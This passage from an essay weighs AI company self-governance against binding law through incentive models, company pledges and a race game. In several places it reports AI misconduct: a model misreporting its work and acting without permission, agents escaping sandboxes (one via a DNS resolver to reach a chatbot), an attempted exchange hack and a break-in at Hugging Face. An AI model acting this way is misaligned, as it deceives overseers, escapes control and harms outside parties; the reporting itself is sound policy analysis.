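*g* > *p* × min(*h*, *w*),

where *g* is what it gains by not waiting, *p* is the chance that the early release causes a disaster, *h* is the damage and *w* is the company's value. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Imagine that a company of that size would gain $20 billion by releasing early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so it ought to wait. But its own expected loss is at most $14 billion, so it goes ahead.

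If the possible damage were $1 billion instead, the company could pay for all of it, and the incentive would work properly as long as the victims could prove their case. Customers and courts therefore do more to discourage common, moderate harms, such as those from a faulty payment agent, than the catastrophes that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. Many of the victims of a catastrophe would never have been customers. Executives also care about more than money and may not want to be remembered for causing an epidemic, but relying on that means hoping for good leaders rather than having an incentive that also works on bad ones.

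### Did the EU copy the companies?

Gadinis offers a historical argument for taking in-house governance seriously. He writes that AI companies built governance structures first and the law followed, though people assume that governance begins when governments act. His boldest example is the EU's AI Act, which he says copied the firms' regime "almost intact", including its rulemaking, executive review and monitoring.

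These oversight structures are real. Gadinis writes that Microsoft has put over 1,900 cases through its Sensitive Uses review since 2019, including 450 in the past year. That is nearly nine a week, almost twice the average rate of the earlier years. The figures are consistent with Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, in which the company reported over 900 cases since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023.

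The number of cases doesn't show how often the review changed anything, because a review that approved all 1,900 would have the same total. Gadinis mentions one refusal, of real-time facial recognition for police body cameras. This appears to be the decision that Microsoft's president made public in April 2019, at the start of the period. There may be many more refusals, and a company has good reasons to keep a customer's rejected project private. But readers would need the number of refusals to judge whether the review can block profitable work.

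The claim about the AI Act is partly right, and it fits best where the Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December, the same month EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act. In 2025 the EU issued a code of practice to help developers comply. It calls for a safety and security framework and a report on each model, which resemble the companies' own frameworks and system cards.

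Most of the Act has other origins, so "almost intact" is an exaggeration. Its central method is to sort products by risk, require makers of high-risk products to show that they meet the requirements before selling them, and have national authorities monitor the market afterwards. The EU has long regulated lifts, toys and medical devices in much the same way. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained this method, more than two years before the first safety framework. The proposal also banned some uses outright, which no company's internal review could do for the whole market. The Act and Microsoft's programme do share some features, such as risk assessment and monitoring after launch, but both could have borrowed these from older practice in risk management.

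California gives Gadinis a better example. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which they already did voluntarily, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Because companies had tried publishing frameworks first, legislators could see roughly what it involved and what it cost. A country that wrote its rules before anyone had run a capability test would probably have written worse ones.

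Californian legislators would have had no reason to write the companies' voluntary practice into law if it had satisfied them. Gadinis doesn't think voluntary practice is enough either. "Nobody independent checks that the process happened," he writes, and he points to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to check the chief executive's power and failed when it tried to. He wants a written standard and outside auditors, under a body that answers to neither the companies nor the White House.

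## Have companies kept to their own rules when it was costly?

AI companies have several times given up money or time for safety, usually because their leaders chose to and seldom because a rule the company had already published required it. This weakens the case for company self-governance, because a rule is most useful when the people in charge would rather ignore it.

Few cases are a good test of whether a company keeps its own rules. In a good test, the company made a promise in advance, keeping it would require a real sacrifice, and at least some of the evidence comes from outside the company.

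### Lost customers and withheld models

The clearest case of a company keeping to its rules despite serious consequences is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the department pressed the company to drop those limits, and Anthropic refused. The department then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks.

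In this case, the company made its promise first and then lost a lot by keeping it, and some of the evidence comes from its opponent. But the department could still get a capable model from someone else. A company that keeps its word controls what its own product does, though this may have little effect on the customer's actions.

Two months later, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos, from general sale, though no written rule required it to. The company wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark. Eight days before the release, Anthropic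 had filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, so the delay had evidently not ruined its finances.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The day before the conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

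The confirmation followed a *Wall Street Journal* story by Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, which gives the reasons. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks alone, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

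OpenAI lost a product it had been about to sell, and Zeff calls that rare for a major developer. But these faults would also have annoyed customers. The manufacturing firm would not pay for an agent that lied about which invoices it had settled, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons not to sell the product. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell. A harder test of whether a company keeps to its rules would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

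### Pauses in training

OpenAI's written framework did slow the company down in August 2026. Its unreleased model Astra performed so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). As the framework requires at that level, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

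This is the best example of a published rule slowing valuable work. Constantin is less impressed by the timing, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the weeks before.

The slowdown was also partial and fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months later. The company may have met all its own conditions by then, but outsiders had little way to check. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote in a post on 29 September that he had called on OpenAI to reconsider the release and was still waiting for answers (quoted in lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*).

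OpenAI's two broader pauses came after accidents. The first lasted two weeks in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned of the pause only after it ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, links the company's new safeguards to that attack and to the early evidence about Astra.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An agent doing an information-search task was supposed to have no internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI says an automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. The company disclosed the escape five days afterwards and stopped training its most advanced models.

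The pause delayed research but didn't reduce sales, because ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Kahn adds that OpenAI's disclosure may have been incomplete, because the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend.

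Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January, although no accident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described this as one of the steps the company was taking alone, and called for laws to slow AI development. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on making models more capable.

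Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before. The real loss is smaller, because staff can keep preparing the model and use the computers for other work.

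Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. A share price can move for many reasons on a single day, but the rise makes it harder to argue that shareholders will always force a company to hurry. The main weakness of this case as evidence is that the public has only the company's word that training would otherwise have begun in November.

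Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without people involved. The wait gives staff time to find a model's faults before it can pass them on. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Amodei had previously called for 60 days and acknowledged the difference. The rule dates from 30 November, so it is too new to count as a promise kept.

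Amodei claims in his essay that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

### A failed removal, a broken pledge and three dismissals

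The best-known attempt to use a company's own checks against its leader took place at OpenAI in 2023. The company's charter states that its primary duty is to humanity, and its nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

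Accounts differ on whether the dismissal was about safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Either way, the directors had full legal authority but could not enforce their decision, because the staff and the main investor could take the company's value elsewhere. Any board committee that wants to halt a profitable model, including the committees in the White House accord, could face the same threat.

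OpenAI made a measurable pledge in July 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

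At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on the safety tests and limitations of all significant new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 but did not publish a report on it until about three weeks later, and that first report was brief. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. In reply, Google called the March version experimental, though anyone could use it.

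Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings, which is harder to weigh. The report makes the executives look careless in hindsight, but to judge them fairly we would also need to know how many other warnings they received, how many they acted on and how specific these ones were. OpenAI's handling of the alerts before the Hugging Face attack does give the general charge some support.

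On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job.

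Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can send an evaluator more than company policy allows, and executives can punish that more harshly because the information embarrasses them. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, whether METR was entitled to receive it, and how OpenAI treats staff who break the same policies without embarrassing the company. The three also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the company has damaged a safeguard it depends on, whatever its reasons for the dismissals.

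### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, and to keep it paused until they were.

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its policy, which required security good enough to stop most thieves from stealing the model's weights. It revised the policy so that this standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the change came about a week before Anthropic announced that the third level's protections were in place. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but Anthropic would have been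 more convincing if it had changed the rule long before it had to comply.

The larger change came in February 2026, within days of the dispute with the Defense Department, when Version 3 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. In its place, the company publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that capability tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

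OpenAI had added its own exception in April 2025, which allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, preferring to deal with it through its usage rules.

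Some revisions made the rules stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and began to address models that might resist being corrected or shut down. Frameworks from 2023 described tests that nobody had yet run, so companies had good reason to revise them.

Kaplan's argument is serious. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place within weeks, the pause may leave everyone less safe. The argument assumes that rivals are close behind and would be more dangerous. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and the least careful company then sets the standard for all of them. A promise with this exception binds a company only while its competitors behave well, which is also when the promise is easiest to keep.

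Amodei believes that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts such a practice and some recruits choose the company because of it, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He writes that those employers then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees two problems. Candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would exaggerate its importance to rivals. And a company that stays near the front of AI development to influence the others gives them a reason to go faster.

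The events of 2026 partly support each man's view. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model, so it was able to show restraint without that promise. Altman published a call for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's essay, though a company gives up much less by publishing a statement than by delaying a model.

### Studies that score the promises

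Individual cases can mislead, so a few groups have tried to score companies systematically. The most direct attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had signed. Companies earned slightly more than half the available points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent.

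Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent and zeros for 11 of the 16. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, though the company may have strong security it hasn't disclosed. The study therefore measures how far the public can check companies' promises, and outsiders should trust those promises no further than that. OpenAI's high score reflected good disclosure in 2025, which did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

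The promise companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks is simpler to check. METR counted 12 of the 20 companies that had signed as having published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a full version within three months and missed that date too.

Other studies grade what companies do or publish, whether or not they promised it. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025,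 partly because the criteria were tougher and the group of companies was different.

All these scores give no extra weight to promises that are harder to keep. A company can earn points for funding research and publishing documents, then fail on the one occasion when safety would have meant giving up a launch. The studies are good at exposing companies that break even easy promises, but they reveal much less about whether companies keep the hard ones.

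### What outsiders never hear about

The following table sets out the main cases by date, including how each became public.

| Case | Rule or promise | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team, 2023–24 | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | Less computing for products | Reportedly gave far less | Leaks |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Duty to humanity, power to dismiss the chief executive | Loss of staff and investment | Dismissed him, took him back | Public events |
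| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Report on each significant model | A later launch | Published the report weeks late | Anyone could see |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Bans on certain military uses | Government business | Kept the bans | Both sides' public actions |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | None that required it | About two months of general sales | Limited access | Company announcement |
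| OpenAI's warnings, 2026 | Internal safety review | Slower work | Reportedly brushed them aside | Newspaper report |
| OpenAI's first pause, July 2026 | None known | Two weeks of training | Paused after an attack | Company announcement, afterwards |
| Astra, August 2026 | Safeguards at the "Critical" level | Slower development | Paused part of the work | Company announcement |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | None known | Research time | Paused after an escape | Company announcement |
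| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An internal safety bar | An October launch | Shelved the model | Newspaper report, then confirmation |
| OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Policy protecting staff who raise concerns | Tolerating awkward disclosures | Fired three researchers, reasons disputed | Statements from both sides |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | None that required it | At least six weeks | Postponed training | Company announcement |
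| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | New promise | Two weeks for each new frontier model | Too early to tell | Company announcement |

Companies announced most of the restraint in this table themselves, while several of the failures became public through leaks. It would be a mistake to count the rows and calculate how often companies keep their word, because the result depends on how likely each kind of decision is to become public. Among decisions where a rule was costly,

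true ratio of kept to broken = observed ratio × (*b* / *k*),

where *b* is the share of broken rules that outsiders hear about and *k* is the share of kept rules that they hear about.

The same known cases can be consistent with very different rates of compliance. Suppose outsiders know of six rules kept and four broken. If companies publicise their good decisions and hide the bad ones, so that a kept rule is five times as likely to become known, the true ratio of kept to broken rules is 1.5 × 1/5 = 0.3, and companies keep their rules only 23 per cent of the time. If scandals are instead twice as likely to become known as quiet compliance, the true ratio is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and companies keep their rules 75 per cent of the time.

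The public record may miss both cases where companies kept their rules and cases where they broke them. When a reviewer asks for another week of tests and gets it, the news is unlikely to cover it. Former employees may also have kept quiet about problems, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed this, Altman apologised and the company released former staff from the agreements. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints.

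Many of the decisions that matter probably draw less attention than an announced pause or a scandal. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The company said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The decision to compress the tests broke no clear rule and would normally have stayed private.

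Companies could make their record much easier to judge by publishing how often they followed internal safety recommendations. OpenAI, for example, could disclose how many times its Safety Advisory Group had recommended a delay and how many times its leaders had agreed.

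## Why do critics say that only binding law will do?

Better disclosure would show how often companies keep their promises, but would not force them to. Critics of self-governance argue that only law can do that, for five reasons. First, much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company that causes it. Second, competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Third, outsiders cannot check whether companies do what they promise. Fourth, companies tend to drop promises that carry no penalty. Fifth, some decisions about AI are so important that the public should make them, even if companies would make them well.

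Not everyone who accepts most of these premises concludes that law is the only answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf comes close, arguing that outside monitoring of AI companies fails without government force and the threat of heavy fines. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, went further in 2024, saying that companies "lack the right incentives" and that federal legislation "must be passed" for advanced AI to be safe, as Mowshowitz quotes him in *RTFB*. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a more modest claim in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. He thinks self-regulation alone won't ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest.

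The claim that only binding law will do is hard to establish, because its defenders have to rule out every other restraint on a company as well as the company's own promises. Lawsuits, insurers, customers and deals between rivals might each provide some restraint.

### Harm to people outside the company

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's cybersecurity test and nothing to gain from it, but it still had to deal with the break-in. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will take too many such risks, because other people suffer most of the harm.

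Courts can correct this by making the company pay. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a strong reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide in advance how. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and victims first have to find out who harmed them. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, even OpenAI did not yet know whose agents were responsible. If victims trace only one attack in four and win full compensation for it, the company can expect to pay for only a quarter of the damage.

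Liability is itself a kind of law, so people who prefer it to regulation disagree with the critics mainly about timing. They want courts to act after the harm instead of an agency acting before it. Karpf has some sympathy for this view and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable. The congressman Sam Liccardo would protect companies from state liability for a given type of risk if a federal centre judged that their models matched the best safety practice in the industry. He expects the centre to raise its standard as the best companies improve. If it did so too slowly, victims would lose their claims and companies would have less reason to improve.

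Insurance can turn a distant risk into a bill that a company must pay today. In the earlier example of a company tempted to release a model early, a fair premium would be $50 billion, more than the $20 billion it stood to gain, so a company required to insure itself fully would wait. But no insurer could pay a $5 trillion claim. The world's reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and they have no such record for AI catastrophes. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. A company also has little reason to buy cover for more than it could lose unless a law requires it to, as American law does for nuclear plants.

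### Two labs and an early release

Even a company that cares about outsiders may feel that it can't wait for its rivals. Suppose two labs have each trained a model that needs three more months of safety tests. If both wait, each earns 6. If both release early, neither gains a lead, both lose business because of accidents, and each earns 3. If only one releases early, it takes its rival's customers and earns 8, while the rival earns 1. These payoffs are illustrative.

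| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| Lab A releases early | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B waits, A earns 8 by releasing early and 6 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 3 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. Either way, A earns 2 more by releasing early, and so does B. Both therefore release early and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

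A law can change the outcome by fining labs that release early. Waiting becomes each lab's best choice, whatever the other does, if

*q* × *F* > 2,

where *q* is the chance that the authority detects an early release and *F* is the fine. If it detects one early release in ten, the fine has to be above 20, which is more than two and a half times the most a lab can earn. The lab might not have that much money. If inspectors detect half of early releases, a fine above 4 is enough. Inspectors and fines can partly replace each other, but a law with large fines and no inspectors may deter nobody. When the law works, no lab pays the fine and each earns 6 instead of 3.

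OpenAI accepts the premise about competition. In November 2026, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Waiting may sometimes hurt a lab less than the table assumes. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced that it would delay its next model, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost it most of its business.

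### When labs could wait without a law

Customers and recruits could impose the penalty instead of a government. If they would reduce the payoff of a lab that skipped its tests by more than 2, both labs would wait. They are more likely to penalize a lab whose payment agent lies to its customers than one whose model helps someone else build a weapon.

Repeated dealings could also do the job. Labs compete again with every new model, so each can wait as long as the other does and threaten to release early for ever after if the other breaks the pattern. Let *δ* be the weight a lab gives to its earnings from the next model, compared with its earnings from this one. Waiting every time is worth 6/(1 − *δ*). Releasing early is worth 8 now and 3 for each later model, or 8 + 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Waiting is at least as good if

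6 ≥ 8 − 5*δ*, which means *δ* ≥ 0.4.

A lab that cares about the next model even half as much as this one would therefore wait, even without a law. This is a serious objection to the claim that only law will do, but it depends on labs noticing quickly when one of them cheats. If a lab can release *k* models early before its rival finds out, the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.4. With four such models, *δ*, the weight the lab gives the next model relative to this one, has to be at least about 0.8. A skipped launch test may be easy to hide, especially if the model seems to work.

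The threat also fails if a lab expects the race to end soon. Suppose it believes there is a 70 per cent chance that this model will decide the race by building better successors faster than any rival can. The chance of a next round is then at most 30 per cent, so *δ* cannot be above 0.3, and the lab releases early. Amodei writes that AI is already starting to help build its successors across the industry. The case for law is therefore stronger if he is right about where the technology is heading than if AI progress remains a long contest with many rounds.

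Labs could instead sign a contract that penalises any lab that releases early, but competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some forms of coordination on pace "will require government support". An exemption from competition law would be a smaller step than regulation, since it would permit an agreement without requiring one.

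A national law has a similar weakness, because its fines do not reach a lab in another country. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), the newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei wants to slow Chinese developers with export controls on chips and to make a deal with China. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that the deal would require safety tests before release, ban uses such as designing biological weapons and limit how fast AI may improve itself.

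### Promises that nobody can check

A fine or a rival's threat works only if someone finds out about the breach. Outsiders currently rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

Companies can answer this premise by giving outsiders access. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed an open letter in September 2026 calling on all frontier companies to do so. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini. They want embedded evaluators to have the access of a senior employee, full editorial control and protection from retaliation, and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They addressed the letter to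 companies, although news reports have presented it as part of a growing call for regulation, and they describe embedded evaluation as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" other outside oversight. The letter supports the premise that outsiders need to see more, but it does not commit the signatories to the view that only a law can secure that access.

Karpf thinks binding law is necessary. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that evaluators with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would eventually apply to work there. If people invested in the company's success paid the evaluators as much as Anthropic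 pays its staff, he says, the evaluators would depend on those people. He expects the relationship between the evaluators and the company to resemble the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company it audited, which collapsed in 2001.

Enron is an awkward example for Karpf, because American law already required public companies to have outside auditors. Enron chose Arthur Andersen and paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors. The earlier law had required audits but let the company choose and pay its auditor, and an AI law could repeat that mistake. Karpf's point about salaries also applies to government inspectors, who would earn less than the engineers whose work they inspect.

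A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that authorities learn what happened either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. The company also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. This premise supports a law that lets inspectors look for themselves.

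### Promises that carry no penalty

John Thornhill's *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind distrust their old employers and accuse them of giving safety too little weight. They know the companies from the inside, though people who leave a company in protest are unlikely to be typical of its staff. The public record is more mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but it kept its limits on military use even when that lost it government business.

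Critics can make their case even if companies usually keep their word. Suppose a company keeps a costly promise nine times out of ten. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That might be good enough for publishing reports on time, but it is alarming if one broken promise could lead to the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

Amodei's own voluntary steps show how a company may promise less when its rivals don't have to make the same promise. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. A critic can treat the gap as proof that voluntary promises are weak. Amodei can reply that it shows why he wants a law, since a 90-day wait would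 put Anthropic at far less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to wait as well.

A company could also penalize itself by depositing money with a trustee, who would give the money away if the company released a model before finishing its tests. In the two-lab game, a deposit above 2 would work as well as a fine, provided the trustee always noticed an early release. The company would have to offer the deposit before it knew how much it would lose by keeping its promise to finish the tests, and let the trustee inspect its work.

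Legislators can write duties without penalties too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. With too few staff, they would often miss it, and the mandatory test would delay a dangerous model without stopping it.

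### Decisions that belong to the public

The last premise would hold even if every company were careful, honest and rich enough to pay for any damage. Suppose a lab could build a system that passed every safety test and would replace most office workers within three years. The tests would not settle whether one company should decide for everyone else to release it. Liability and insurance would not settle that either, because they deal with harm rather than with who has the authority to decide.

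Company leaders largely agree that society should help decide how AI is developed and used. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and gives this as one reason to slow down.

Customers already influence companies by choosing what to buy, but their influence depends on how much they spend. A bank with 50,000 employees therefore has far more influence than a clerk who is about to lose her job. Companies can also consult the public. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft rules for an experimental model, and OpenAI paid for ten trials of public participation, but neither company had to act on the results.

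A better reply is that private firms have always changed other people's lives without a public vote, as they did with the smartphone. Critics therefore have to explain why AI is different, and their best explanation is that some of its effects may be impossible to reverse or avoid. A person who can live without a smartphone, with some inconvenience, still can't opt out of an epidemic. This argument is persuasive for systems that could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, but it gives much less support for a public vote on an ordinary payment agent.

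Letting officials decide does not automatically give the public a say. ARI, an American advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained in July of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to The Next Web's *The US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). Citizens cannot argue against rules they have never seen, so the premise that the public should have a say supports published law over the discretion of either officials or companies.

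It also raises the problem of which public should decide, since people in Brazil are affected by the same models but would have no vote on an American law. Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor at the University of Queensland, wants an international body like those for aviation and nuclear energy. He thinks national laws are not enough, and that even an imperfect international body would be better than "merely trusting AI firms to do the right thing".

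### What the companies would make mandatory

Some of the companies that critics want to regulate are asking for regulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Recent essays by their leaders differ on what a government could stop and when.

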